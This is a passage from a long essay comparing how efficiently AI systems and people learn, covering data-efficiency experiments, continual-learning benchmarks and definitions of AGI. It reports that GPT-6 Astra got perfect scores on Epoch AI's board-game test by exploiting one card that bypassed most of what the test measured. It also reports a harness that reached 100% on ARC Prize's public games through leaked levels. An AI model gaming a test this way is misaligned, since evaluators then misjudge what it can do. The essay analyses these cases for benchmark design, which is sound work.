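These laws don't predict skill directly, so a very large model might have only a slightly lower loss and yet be much better at learning from a few examples. The calculation suggests that size alone probably wouldn't close the gap in language prediction, but it doesn't rule out a large improvement in other abilities.

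### Experiments with scarce data

Until recently, researchers had little reason to use less text, because more was easy to get. Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power. Patel happens to give the same figure for a person.

Making the model larger or repeating the text more often improved results at first, then worsened them because the model was memorising the text. To prevent this, the researchers used weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero during training, at up to 30 times the usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called an ensemble. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models matched what the standard method would achieve with 3.75 times as much text.

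The paper's headline figure of 5.17 is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size. It already includes the benefit of size, so multiplying it by 8.5 would count that benefit twice. Even at 5.17, a person's share of text would be worth only about a billion tokens, or one ten-thousandth of 10 trillion.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a contest to train the best model on 100 million tokens, has produced a larger data saving. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as many. The ensemble has 180 parameters for each token, whereas Chinchilla had one for every 20 tokens. Xu and colleagues got a smaller gain by also training their models on copies of the text with random words hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

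Another approach is to have a model write more text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, cut each document into pieces and had another model explain how each piece led to the next. With 32 explanations per document, training on the result worked as well as training on 1.8 times as much real text. The model that wrote the explanations, Llama 3.1 8B, had itself learned from trillions of tokens, so part of the saving may come from that earlier training. The researchers argue from further tests that this doesn't account for all of the saving.

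Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, from Yang and colleagues (2025), largely avoids this problem. A model learns from pairs of related documents in the existing training text to write one from the other, then produces new documents for further training. The researchers tested this on models of 3 and 6 billion parameters with up to a trillion tokens, a much larger scale than in the other experiments. The new documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much fresh text would have given. This reduces the data needed by less than a factor of twelve, because the first extra text helps most.

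Game-playing programs have come closer to human data efficiency. EfficientZero V2 builds a model of each game as it plays, uses the model to look ahead, and learns repeatedly from old moves. Within the two hours of play that the Atari 100k benchmark allows, it beat the human baseline on 15 of 26 games, despite starting with no knowledge of the world. But on Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

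Dreamer 4, which practised inside its own model of Minecraft, outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times more data. It also learned most of what the controls do when only 100 of its 2,500 hours of recordings included the player's keystrokes and mouse movements. Still, 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and the rules of Minecraft are much simpler than those of an office.

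### Paying for data with computing

Nearly all of these methods use more computing for each piece of real data. An ensemble trains many models instead of one, and Dreamer 4 and EfficientZero V2 add simulated play. The LessWrong essay concludes that developers will have to use more computing to get most further savings in data, though a few techniques reduce both.

A later paper has cast doubt on its main example of such a technique. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, before giving them any language. They reported better results than with ordinary text, even with ten times as much of it. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a gain of 5.4% on a standard measure of prediction. They then started the training from smaller random numbers, which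 improved both methods but improved the ordinary one enough to close the gap.

With the same amount of computing, training on ordinary text was always at least as good for predicting language as training on automata. Automata helped when that training was added to the training on text and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. Models also forgot what they had learned from the automata once they moved on to language.

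Extra computing may save less data at the scale of leading models. Kim and colleagues expect their fivefold data saving to hold with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues found that repeated and paraphrased text helps larger models less. By their fitted formula, for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, repeating the text, however many times, would help at most as much as adding four times that amount of fresh text. For a trillion-parameter model, the limit would be about a fifth of the original amount. The largest model used to fit the formula had 600 million parameters, so the trillion-parameter figure is only a rough guide. The formula also doesn't cover ensembles.

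The trade-off applies to known methods. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes it as increasingly plausible that people learn with less total computing than large models use, as well as less data. If so, a better method exists. The essay suggests training enormous networks on small amounts of text, with large, repeated changes to the weights to prevent memorising. This resembles the recipe of Kim and colleagues, but nobody has tried it with trillions of parameters. Byrnes also expects a better algorithm, and he thinks it would run on far less hardware.

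### The dispute over driving

Driving is the most popular example of the gap and one of the hardest to interpret. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if 16 years of growing up count as practice, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla use 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than the teenager.

The figure depends on the company. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving system. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times the waking life of a 16-year-old. Waymo's cars had driven roughly 200 million miles by themselves when the LessWrong essay appeared, which at the same speed is about 70 times the teenager's waking life. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Neither total measures how much data the systems needed, because the companies collect miles simply by operating cars.

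The LessWrong essay attributes much of the gap to the car's computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion parameters, so the network that steers the car has about 3,000 times fewer parameters than a brain if each synapse counts as one. A network that small needs more data to make up for its size, like the small language models that developers train on 2,000 tokens per parameter. The essay also argues that the lack of a world model can't explain the gap, because both companies already train their systems in simulated worlds.

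Byrnes replies that his comparison never depended on the size of the companies' data. His test lets the algorithm learn about the world in general before its 30 hours of driving. He argues that using an algorithm that could pass would be much easier than doing what Waymo and Tesla have done, so somebody would have used one if anyone knew of one. He does not accept that the only obstacles are the memory in the car or the price of computing.

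The essay's author concedes that some ideas are missing, especially for building a world model that carries over to new tasks, but expects them to resemble existing methods. The author gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after roughly two years of varied real driving. The enlarged system would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. If the two years are continuous, they total about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times a learner's 30 hours of driving but less than a fifth of the time a 16-year-old has spent awake. Even if the prediction came true, both those who count only driving practice and those who count all waking experience could cite it as support.

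Byrnes is right that no existing system passes his test, and the author doesn't claim otherwise. They disagree about how much of the shortfall a larger network would remove. Robots offer some evidence, since a laboratory robot can use a much bigger computer than a car can carry. According to Patel, people learn to control a robot arm remotely within hours, while AI still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with one after millions of hours of demonstrations. This supports Byrnes's view, although robot data is patchy and the networks are still far smaller than a brain.

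A more direct experiment would be to train a driving network much too large for any car on only a few hundred hours of real driving, and run it in a data centre. If it drove about as well as a new human driver, the car's limited memory would have been the main obstacle. If it still needed millions of hours, a larger computer would not solve the problem.

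## How to test whether a system learns on the job

The comparisons of text and driving data cover only learning during training. Measuring how efficiently a system learns on the job requires a different test, because most AI tests give the model no chance to learn. The tester gives it a problem, records the answer, clears its memory and moves on. In Snorkel AI's talk transcript *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), UC Berkeley doctoral student Parth Asawa compares this to watching a person do two tasks and pretending they forgot the first before starting the second.

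### Comparing a system with itself

A tester could instead let the model keep what it learns over a long series of similar tasks. But a high score might only show that the model was already good at the work, and a rising score might mean that the later tasks were easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with both problems by running each system through the same series twice. In one run the system keeps its experience. In the other, the testers return it to its original state after every task. They call the difference between the two scores the gain:

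$$g_t = r_t^{\text{kept}} - r_t^{\text{wiped}}$$

Here r is the system's score on task number t. A task that is unusually hard for the system is hard in both runs, so its difficulty cancels out.

Different tasks have different scales, and a system that starts near the top has little room to improve. To allow for this, the researchers divide the average gain by the most that the system could have gained:

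$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r^{\,\text{kept}} - \bar r^{\,\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{wiped}}}$$

The bars mean averages over the series, and r_max is the highest possible average score. Suppose one system averages 80 out of 100 without its experience and 82 with it, while a weaker system averages 40 and 58. The stronger system gained 2 of the 20 points it was missing, or 10%, while the weaker one gained 18 of 60, or 30%. The weaker system therefore learned more from the series, though it still scores lower. Asawa therefore recommends looking at gain, score and cost together.

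The method works only if earlier tasks should help with later ones. Asawa points out that a series of maths competition problems would not work, because solving one problem hardly prepares someone for the next. The tasks have to share something that the system doesn't know at the start, and the system needs feedback that lets it work this out.

Tablan and colleagues made this kind of comparison by having an agent serve bank customers with and without its own notes, but their agent returned to the same cases. A new employee rarely meets exactly the same case twice, so the test should measure whether handling one case helps with a different one.

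### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues' test has six series of problems, 301 in total. Across the series, an AI agent resolves issues in a shared codebase, maps radio signals, estimates patients' survival from a succession of clinical studies, queries a database, plays poker against an opponent with exploitable habits, and forecasts furniture sales. Two or three specialists reviewed each series to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

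In the database series, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The designers gave the tables and columns cryptic names, and stored prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries before answering each question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. Once it knows how the tables are related, it should need fewer queries. Halfway through, the designers rename tables and change the format of some columns, so the agent has to work out which parts of its knowledge are out of date.

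The researchers tested models from early 2026 with several kinds of memory. The simplest was plain in-context learning, in which the whole history stays in the model's input for as long as it fits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with this method had the highest normalised gain, 25.4%. The results for GPT-5.4, which they tested with more kinds of memory than any other model, show how much the choice matters:

| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
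|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which stores memories and retrieves the most relevant ones | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the input | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Codex, a coding agent that condenses long histories | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms systems designed to manage memory. This fits the results for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 did as well as plain in-context learning. Mem0 is somewhat ahead on the test's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, with a gain of 22.4% against 18.9% for plain in-context learning with the same model. The leaderboard's figures differ slightly from the paper's, and the margins of error in the paper are too wide for either order to mean much.

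It is still surprising that elaborate memory systems did not clearly help. Asawa suggests that a model may rely too heavily on what it has written down and so have trouble revising it when new information arrives, though he admits that this is only an intuition.

Some of the mistakes were very basic. In the sales series, a model forecast too many bed frames for New York, lowered its forecast and was told the new number was too low. It then went back to the first number, whereas a person would probably have tried something in between. In the clinical series, a model dismissed useful information around the fifteenth study because it believed the definitions came from a different set of studies, though no such set existed.

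The best system clearly learned in only some of the series. Its sales forecasts improved by the third problem, and its map of radio signals improved steadily. In the codebase, poker and clinical series, its scores with and without experience were nearly the same. In the database series, much of the gain arose because the system often scored zero after the testers wiped its memory, and experience mostly prevented those failures.

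A gain of 25.4% means that the system covered about a quarter of the distance to a perfect score, not that it learned a quarter of what a person would have learned. Even an ideal learner might not reach a perfect score. In the radio series, for example, the scoring counts all 13 channels from the first scan, although some are almost silent for the first 30 of the 90 scans. The system could therefore have learned considerably more than a quarter of what there was to learn.

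The more serious gap is the lack of human results, which Snorkel AI and its partners are still collecting for some of the tasks. The AI results are also dated. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems, none of which used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. For now, the test is therefore more useful for its method than for judging how well current AI learns.

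### Ten attempts at an unfamiliar board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares newer models with people on a board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes missions. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision should not hold them back.

A player repeats the opening part of the game ten times. This part takes an experienced person two to four hours and contains 21 objectives. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and the final score is the better of the last two. The AI has the rulebook from the start, but it has to discover the scored objectives. It can write notes, which are its only way of keeping specific facts through "compaction", when the software condenses its earlier history to make room.

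At first the practice made almost no difference. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported flat scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro over as many as 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below an expert who achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. Models had improved modestly over the previous year, but only because newer ones started with higher scores.

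The models repeatedly made the tactical mistake of taking too much damage. Damage in this game, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, which left about 15 rounds a day to pursue objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and had fewer than eight rounds, compared with about five for random play. The models also experimented too little with their decks. The best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, yet every model used a single type of deck in at least half of its practice games.

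A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which suggests that poor notes were not the whole problem. Epoch AI later wrote a more detailed guide, which helped more.

Later in July, Epoch AI added a version of the wiped run in which the AI gets only two playthroughs, with instructions to score as well as possible immediately. Epoch AI subtracts this result from the result after ten playthroughs to get a learning score. The AI can still learn a little between the two playthroughs, so this score slightly understates the total effect of experience.

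The models available in July had learning scores around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. Epoch AI also noticed that the more capable models took better notes.

#### The human players

To compare these results with people's, Epoch AI recruited 15 players from the personal and professional networks of the test's creators. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. The players used the same game software as the AI and had almost exactly the same information. The results exclude two players who dropped out early.

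The human group was small, at thirteen people, and some of them had played the game before. The comparison is still informative because the people and the AI had the same number of attempts. If both start from similar scores and improve equally over ten playthroughs, they have learned equally efficiently from real trials.

Epoch AI could not erase the players' memories, so it compared their last two playthroughs with their first two. This comparison could exaggerate human learning, because the players knew the first games would not count and might not have tried to score. Epoch AI checked the records and found no one who had treated those games as throwaways.

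Since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, Epoch AI has recorded average scores above the human median, and occasional scores as good as the best person's. More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over the ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 had already gained five objectives, which is hard to reconcile with Ou's finding unless the earlier result depended on the particular version of the experiment. In either case, AI went from showing no learning on this test in July to learning nearly as much as humans within months.

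#### The banned card

Astra's first results on the game were even better. According to Epoch AI, it got perfect scores in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. The card let a player avoid much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently, which is most of what the test was supposed to measure. Epoch AI banned the card and found that this made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models, none of which had fully exploited the card.

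Banning the card prevents the test from measuring a valuable kind of learning at work, which is noticing that one tool makes most of a job unnecessary. The best human player had used the same card. But the discovery might require only one insight, and it is little evidence of whether Astra could learn the rest of the game. A high score with the card also wouldn't show whether Astra found the trick through practice or saw it immediately when it looked up the cards. Comparing that score with the score from a two-playthrough run would help to distinguish the two.

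#### The outside audit

Epoch AI also paid Generality Labs, a company that audits AI tests, to examine the first version. The auditors found the game "extremely well constructed" but were less satisfied with it as a test of continual learning. They thought the set-up held the models back. For instance, the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of strategy. They suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction and giving them many more playthroughs.

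Another suggestion was to test how much notes and compaction contributed. Epoch AI had just introduced a two-playthrough comparison that covered part of this. It declined to force agents to tidy their notes because it considers good note-taking part of the ability it wants to measure. It also tried 18 playthroughs and found little benefit for the extra cost.

The auditors were right that such details matter. When Epoch AI tested different limits on how much history a model could accumulate before compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with a lower limit. That is nearly three objectives, and about as much as most leading models later gained from eight practice games. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse with the lower limit, so no single setting was fair to both.

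### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC Prize's games provide a better comparison with ordinary beginners, because the human players were members of the public seeing each game for the first time. The AI starts under the same conditions. It sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, chooses from a handful of actions, and has to discover what each one does and what counts as winning.

ARC Prize uses unfamiliar games to ensure that the player has something to learn, and counts how many actions it needs. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who got through the first level by luck should have trouble later. The test doesn't include a run in which the system loses its experience.

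#### How the score works

*ARC-AGI-3* gives the formula for scoring one level:

$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI used. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, its efficiency is one half and its score is 25%. If it takes 100, its efficiency is one tenth and its score is 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks a score of 50% would be too generous for an AI that needs twice as many actions as a person.

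An official run would never reach 100 actions in this example, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping the AI once it has used five times the baseline. The lowest score for a completed level is therefore about 4%, and anything slower gets zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five scored levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the total and the last contributes a third, so a player who fails the last level can't score more than 66.7%.

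ARC Prize originally used the second-best person's result on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median finisher because, it explained, some of those second-best results came from a lucky early choice and nobody could match them by reasoning. It also raised the limit on efficiency from 1 to 1.15, so that a player who beats the baseline on most levels can make up for one poor level. Together the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI, which is far too little to explain the results that followed.

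#### From under 1% to 99.9%

When the test came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and Grok-4.20 scored 0.1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with only its own notes and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features.

Those features preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condense long histories. ARC Prize tested the model with and without them at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

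| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The model is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how much of its earlier thinking it could use. The difference reached 80 percentage points at low effort. This is the closest the test comes to comparing the model with and without experience, although the model kept some notes even without OpenAI's features. On the games it solved both with and without those features, preserving its reasoning also made it about 3.7 times faster and roughly halved its token use.

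ARC Prize's account suggests that Astra scored 62.7% by playing some levels very well and failing others, although finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline would give the same score. ARC Prize found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, but that reaching and keeping that understanding is harder for them. It had expected AI to solve games eventually but to need much more exploration than people do.

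Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average when its reasoning was preserved and its effort was set to maximum. That baseline excludes people who never finished. In ARC Prize's published records for the 25 public games, people completed only 145 of 342 attempts (about 42%).

The model's notes show part of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which one line might give the turn number, the player's position and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. It also wrote down the rules it had inferred and planned several moves ahead.

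In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together.

#### What it cost

The 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, some 27 times the $13 that ARC Prize paid a person for each attempt. But Astra completed nearly all the games, while people often failed. At people's 42% completion rate on the public games, each game they completed would cost about $35, including the $5 bonus for success, so Astra was about ten times as expensive. The private games that Astra played are harder, which would narrow the difference further.

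An employer would also have to pay for a person's time, so wages are a better comparison than the price of the energy a brain uses.

The action count does not include Astra's training data. It also does not show whether this kind of learning is enough for AGI, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached AGI.

### What to check before relying on a result

A forecaster who reads that an AI "learns like a human" should check at least the following:

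- **The harness.** Besides asking who built the harness and whether they had seen the tasks, a forecaster should not assume that more software is better. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents became worse at tasks they had previously solved when developers added tools, written skills or specialist agents, although the model stayed the same. In the worst case, a standard measure of retained skill fell by 34.7%.
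- **Leakage.** In August, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 23, 2026* (2026), a newsletter, reported that an Nvidia harness had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC Prize's test by completing all 183 levels. The 25 public games have exactly 183 levels in total. ARC Prize does not accept scores on those games as evidence of progress, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% by replaying human solutions. Secret games are safer, but a developer could still train a model on millions of similar ones.
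- **Single tricks.** It helps to see the score both with and without the trick, and Epoch AI now plans to test new models with its banned card allowed as well as removed. ARC Prize's limit on efficiency has a similar purpose. Without it, a player who found a two-action shortcut through a 20-action level would score so highly there that the level would swamp the rest of the game.
- **Short duration.** The median human attempt at one of ARC Prize's games lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten playthroughs of Epoch AI's board game take an experienced person 20 to 40 hours, about a week of work, and the longest series in *Continual Learning Bench* has 120 problems. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks that each keep an agent busy for at least 12 hours, and its results suggest that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months. But even 12 hours is too short to show whether an agent still has a skill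 a month later.
- **Closed rules.** In ARC Prize's games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the goal never changes. Epoch AI's game has a complete rulebook. The changing database in *Continual Learning Bench* is more like an office, but the agent still finds out promptly whether each answer was right. The newly hired accountant might wait weeks to hear that her manager disliked a memo, and then have to work out why.

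## How to decide whether efficient learning is enough for AGI

A forecaster who trusts a test of learning on the job must still decide what the result implies about AGI. Efficient learning is sufficient for AGI if every system that reaches the learning-efficiency milestone is an AGI, and necessary if every AGI must reach the milestone. A forecast that treats the milestone as AGI will give too early a date if efficient learning isn't sufficient. It may give too late a date if efficient learning isn't necessary, because a system that learns poorly could become an AGI first.

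If AGI means efficient learning, the answer to both questions is yes by definition. They are worth asking only if AGI has the more ordinary meaning of a system that can do roughly the full range of mental work people do.

### The case that it is enough

The argument for sufficiency has three premises:

1. People learned every skill they have.
2. A system that learns as well as a person can acquire any of those skills.
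3. A system that can acquire any of them is general, even before it has acquired them.

If all three are true, Sutskever's eager 15-year-old is an AGI on the first day of school.

The premise that people learned every skill they have is not literally true. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that evolution shaped the abilities that matter most for survival, such as moving around. These tend to be hard for machines, while chess is easy, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. But nobody is born able to keep accounts or remove an appendix, so the premise is true of nearly all the skills employers pay for. The learner still needs the basic abilities those skills depend on.

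People also rarely learn alone. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that intelligence has collective preconditions, including institutions and ways of passing on knowledge. A trainee surgeon needs a hospital that lets her operate. If no hospital would train an AI that learned as well as she does, the AI would never become a surgeon, for lack of opportunity rather than intelligence.

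Ordinary speech gives some support to the premise that potential counts as generality. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people call children gifted because they learn fast, not because they know a lot, and quotes Woodrow's description of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". However, a newborn baby also has that capacity and can't yet do an adult's work. A forecaster therefore needs one date for human-level learning efficiency and a separate estimate of how long the system would take to acquire useful skills. In medicine, for example, a computer could read the literature quickly, but learning from the results of treatment would still take as long as patients take to recover.

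### The same rate, or the same range

The premise that an efficient learner can acquire any human skill is the weakest of the three, because a system could learn quickly without being able to learn everything. Suppose a system masters 19 jobs in half the time a person takes but never learns to calm an angry customer. Its average speed would look excellent even though it lacked a skill most people can learn. Aguilera Briones warns that definitions based on learning may become so tied to one type of abstract puzzle that the test measures only aptitude for those puzzles. Efficiency on a set of tasks is evidence of AGI only to the extent that the set resembles the full range of human work.

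People also differ in how skilled they can become. Few could become chess grandmasters, however much they practiced. A system that became an adequate accountant in four weeks and then never improved would pass a test that compares it with the median newcomer, as the draft milestone does. To do everything that people collectively do, a system would have to match the most talented learners in each field. This matters most for forecasts that extend to superintelligence, since the median newcomer to machine learning doesn't make important discoveries.

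### What else people bring to their work

People are the only known example of general intelligence, and they have motives, long memories and bodies as well as an ability to learn, so it is hard to tell which of these an AGI would need. In *Nature* in 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks tried to separate what intelligence requires from what people happen to have because of how they evolved, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. A useful test is to ask which human work a system could not do without a given trait.

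Aguilera Briones notes that Chollet's definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals. In ARC Prize's games, the player has to work out a goal that the designer chose. A system without curiosity or any concern about mistakes would probably learn more slowly, so the milestone already covers those motives. It doesn't cover the drive to start a project that nobody requested. Most employees get their main goals from someone else, so a system without this drive could still do most jobs, though it probably couldn't found a company.

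Reliability is part of skill, but a simple success rate can hide serious errors. Two bookkeepers may each get 98 of 100 entries right, even though one misspells suppliers' names and the other pays the wrong supplier. The test should therefore set a separate limit on serious errors.

The learning definition omits long-term memory. Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system acquires a skill but not how long it retains it, so a system could score well and still forget the skill by the next morning, which would make it unable to do an ordinary job. A forecaster who wants the milestone to be sufficient for AGI has to add a retention requirement, as the draft milestone does with its check after 30 days.

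Whether an AGI needs a body depends mostly on which skills the definition covers. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed the "Levels of AGI" think physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required. The definition "any skill a human can acquire" is broader and includes physical skills such as plumbing. A system that learned every physical skill as fast as people do might not need new robot hardware. In his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that humanoid robots such as the Unitree G1 could already do a great deal of useful work if AI learned to control them as efficiently as people do.

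### A definition that counts ten abilities

Some researchers reject the premise that a system can be general before it has acquired many skills. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to have at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. They test this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory over more than a century by giving people many mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, and an AGI needs all 100:

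| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's most serious deficit was in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep what it has just learned. The test items resemble tasks from the accountant's first weeks at work. In one, the system has to format a balance sheet to a standard that someone discussed with it earlier in the week. But perfect storage would have raised GPT-5's total only to 67, because the model also lost points on speed, vision and several other abilities.

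Learning from new experience accounts for only 11 of the 100 points, with 10 for storage and one for adapting to feedback on a card-sorting task. A system could therefore score 89 without learning anything on the job. It wouldn't be an AGI, which requires all 100 points, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a system that scored 90 would have a form of "amnesia" if it got no points for storage. Under their definition, learning and remembering are necessary for AGI but far from sufficient.

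This objection to the learning definition is weaker than it seems. A fast learner could acquire the knowledge, reading and mathematics, which make up 30 points. It might not be able to learn to see well or react quickly, but those weaknesses would keep it from mastering some jobs, so a learning test that covered a wide enough range of work would detect them. The main disagreement is about timing, because Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for knowledge that a system lacks now but could acquire next year.

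Hendrycks and colleagues also object to "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. Their main example is a model that holds an entire codebase in its current input because it has no lasting memory. They think this is expensive and will fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. That prediction is reasonable, but it concerns performance, so a test lasting weeks could settle it without any rule about how the memory should work. GPT-5's score of zero is also from 2025. Systems with memory features have since improved over days of play on Epoch AI's board game, so that score is a poor guide to what they can retain.

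### A definition that drops generality

Goldfeder and colleagues propose nearly the reverse, keeping learning and giving up generality. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do, though they leave open how to decide what is useful. They measure this intelligence by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They reject Chollet's view that researchers should measure progress against people, so their standard is higher than the learning-efficiency milestone.

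Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case against generality with chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player in history, but a program that plays far better isn't particularly difficult to write. They conclude that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen only looks good compared with other people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

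The dispute hardly affects forecasts, because a system that could learn everything in that tiny share could do all the work people do, whether or not anyone called it general.

Their argument for specialisation is more relevant. They think an AI that predicts protein structures should not also fold laundry, because training on unrelated tasks can make a system worse at each of them. They cite AlphaFold, which made major progress on protein structure by focusing on that problem alone. They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

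The theorem is weak evidence here because it covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn, whereas human jobs share many skills, such as language and arithmetic. An AGI also doesn't have to beat AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, since it only has to match people.

A system that can adapt to any task humans can do needs as wide a range as an AGI does. Goldfeder and colleagues drop only the requirement that it master everything at once. A system that had to forget medicine to learn law could meet their definition but not that of Hendrycks and colleagues. This difference might matter little in practice if developers could run many copies, each with a different speciality.

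The distinction does affect how to read evidence, because what several systems can do together doesn't show that any one of them can do it all. For example, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

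### Why ARC Prize did not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, an AI beats the test when it at least matches people's action efficiency, averaged over private games it has never seen. Astra did so, and ARC Prize agrees that it surpassed people on this measure, but does not claim that Astra is an AGI. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a top score would not prove that an AI is an AGI. It adds that the games, unlike the real world, have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals.

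This is consistent with ARC Prize's fuller definition, which covers any skill a human can acquire. The games test only a small sample of those skills, so a system could pass them without being an AGI, although failing them can show that it isn't one. ARC Prize had already made the same kind of claim when it released a preview of the test in 2025. The Decoder quoted the project team as saying, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", which doesn't imply that a system becomes an AGI when the gap closes. Marcus makes the same point about benchmarks in general in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*.

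The position is harder to reconcile with the shorter definition on ARC Prize's website, which mentions only learning efficiency. Someone who read only that definition and the result could reasonably conclude that AGI had arrived.

ARC Prize also thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep, and Astra scored just 62.7% that way. This is a weaker reason not to call Astra an AGI, because an employer would use OpenAI's memory features too.

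A bigger problem is that ARC Prize has not said what result would be enough. It is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Very few people could improve a leading AI model, so a system could fail such a test and still learn as well as an ordinary person. By contrast, AGI Society explains that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. A forecaster can check a prediction against a standard like that, whereas a question based on a test that can only rule AGI out may never resolve "yes".

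### Whether a poor learner could be an AGI

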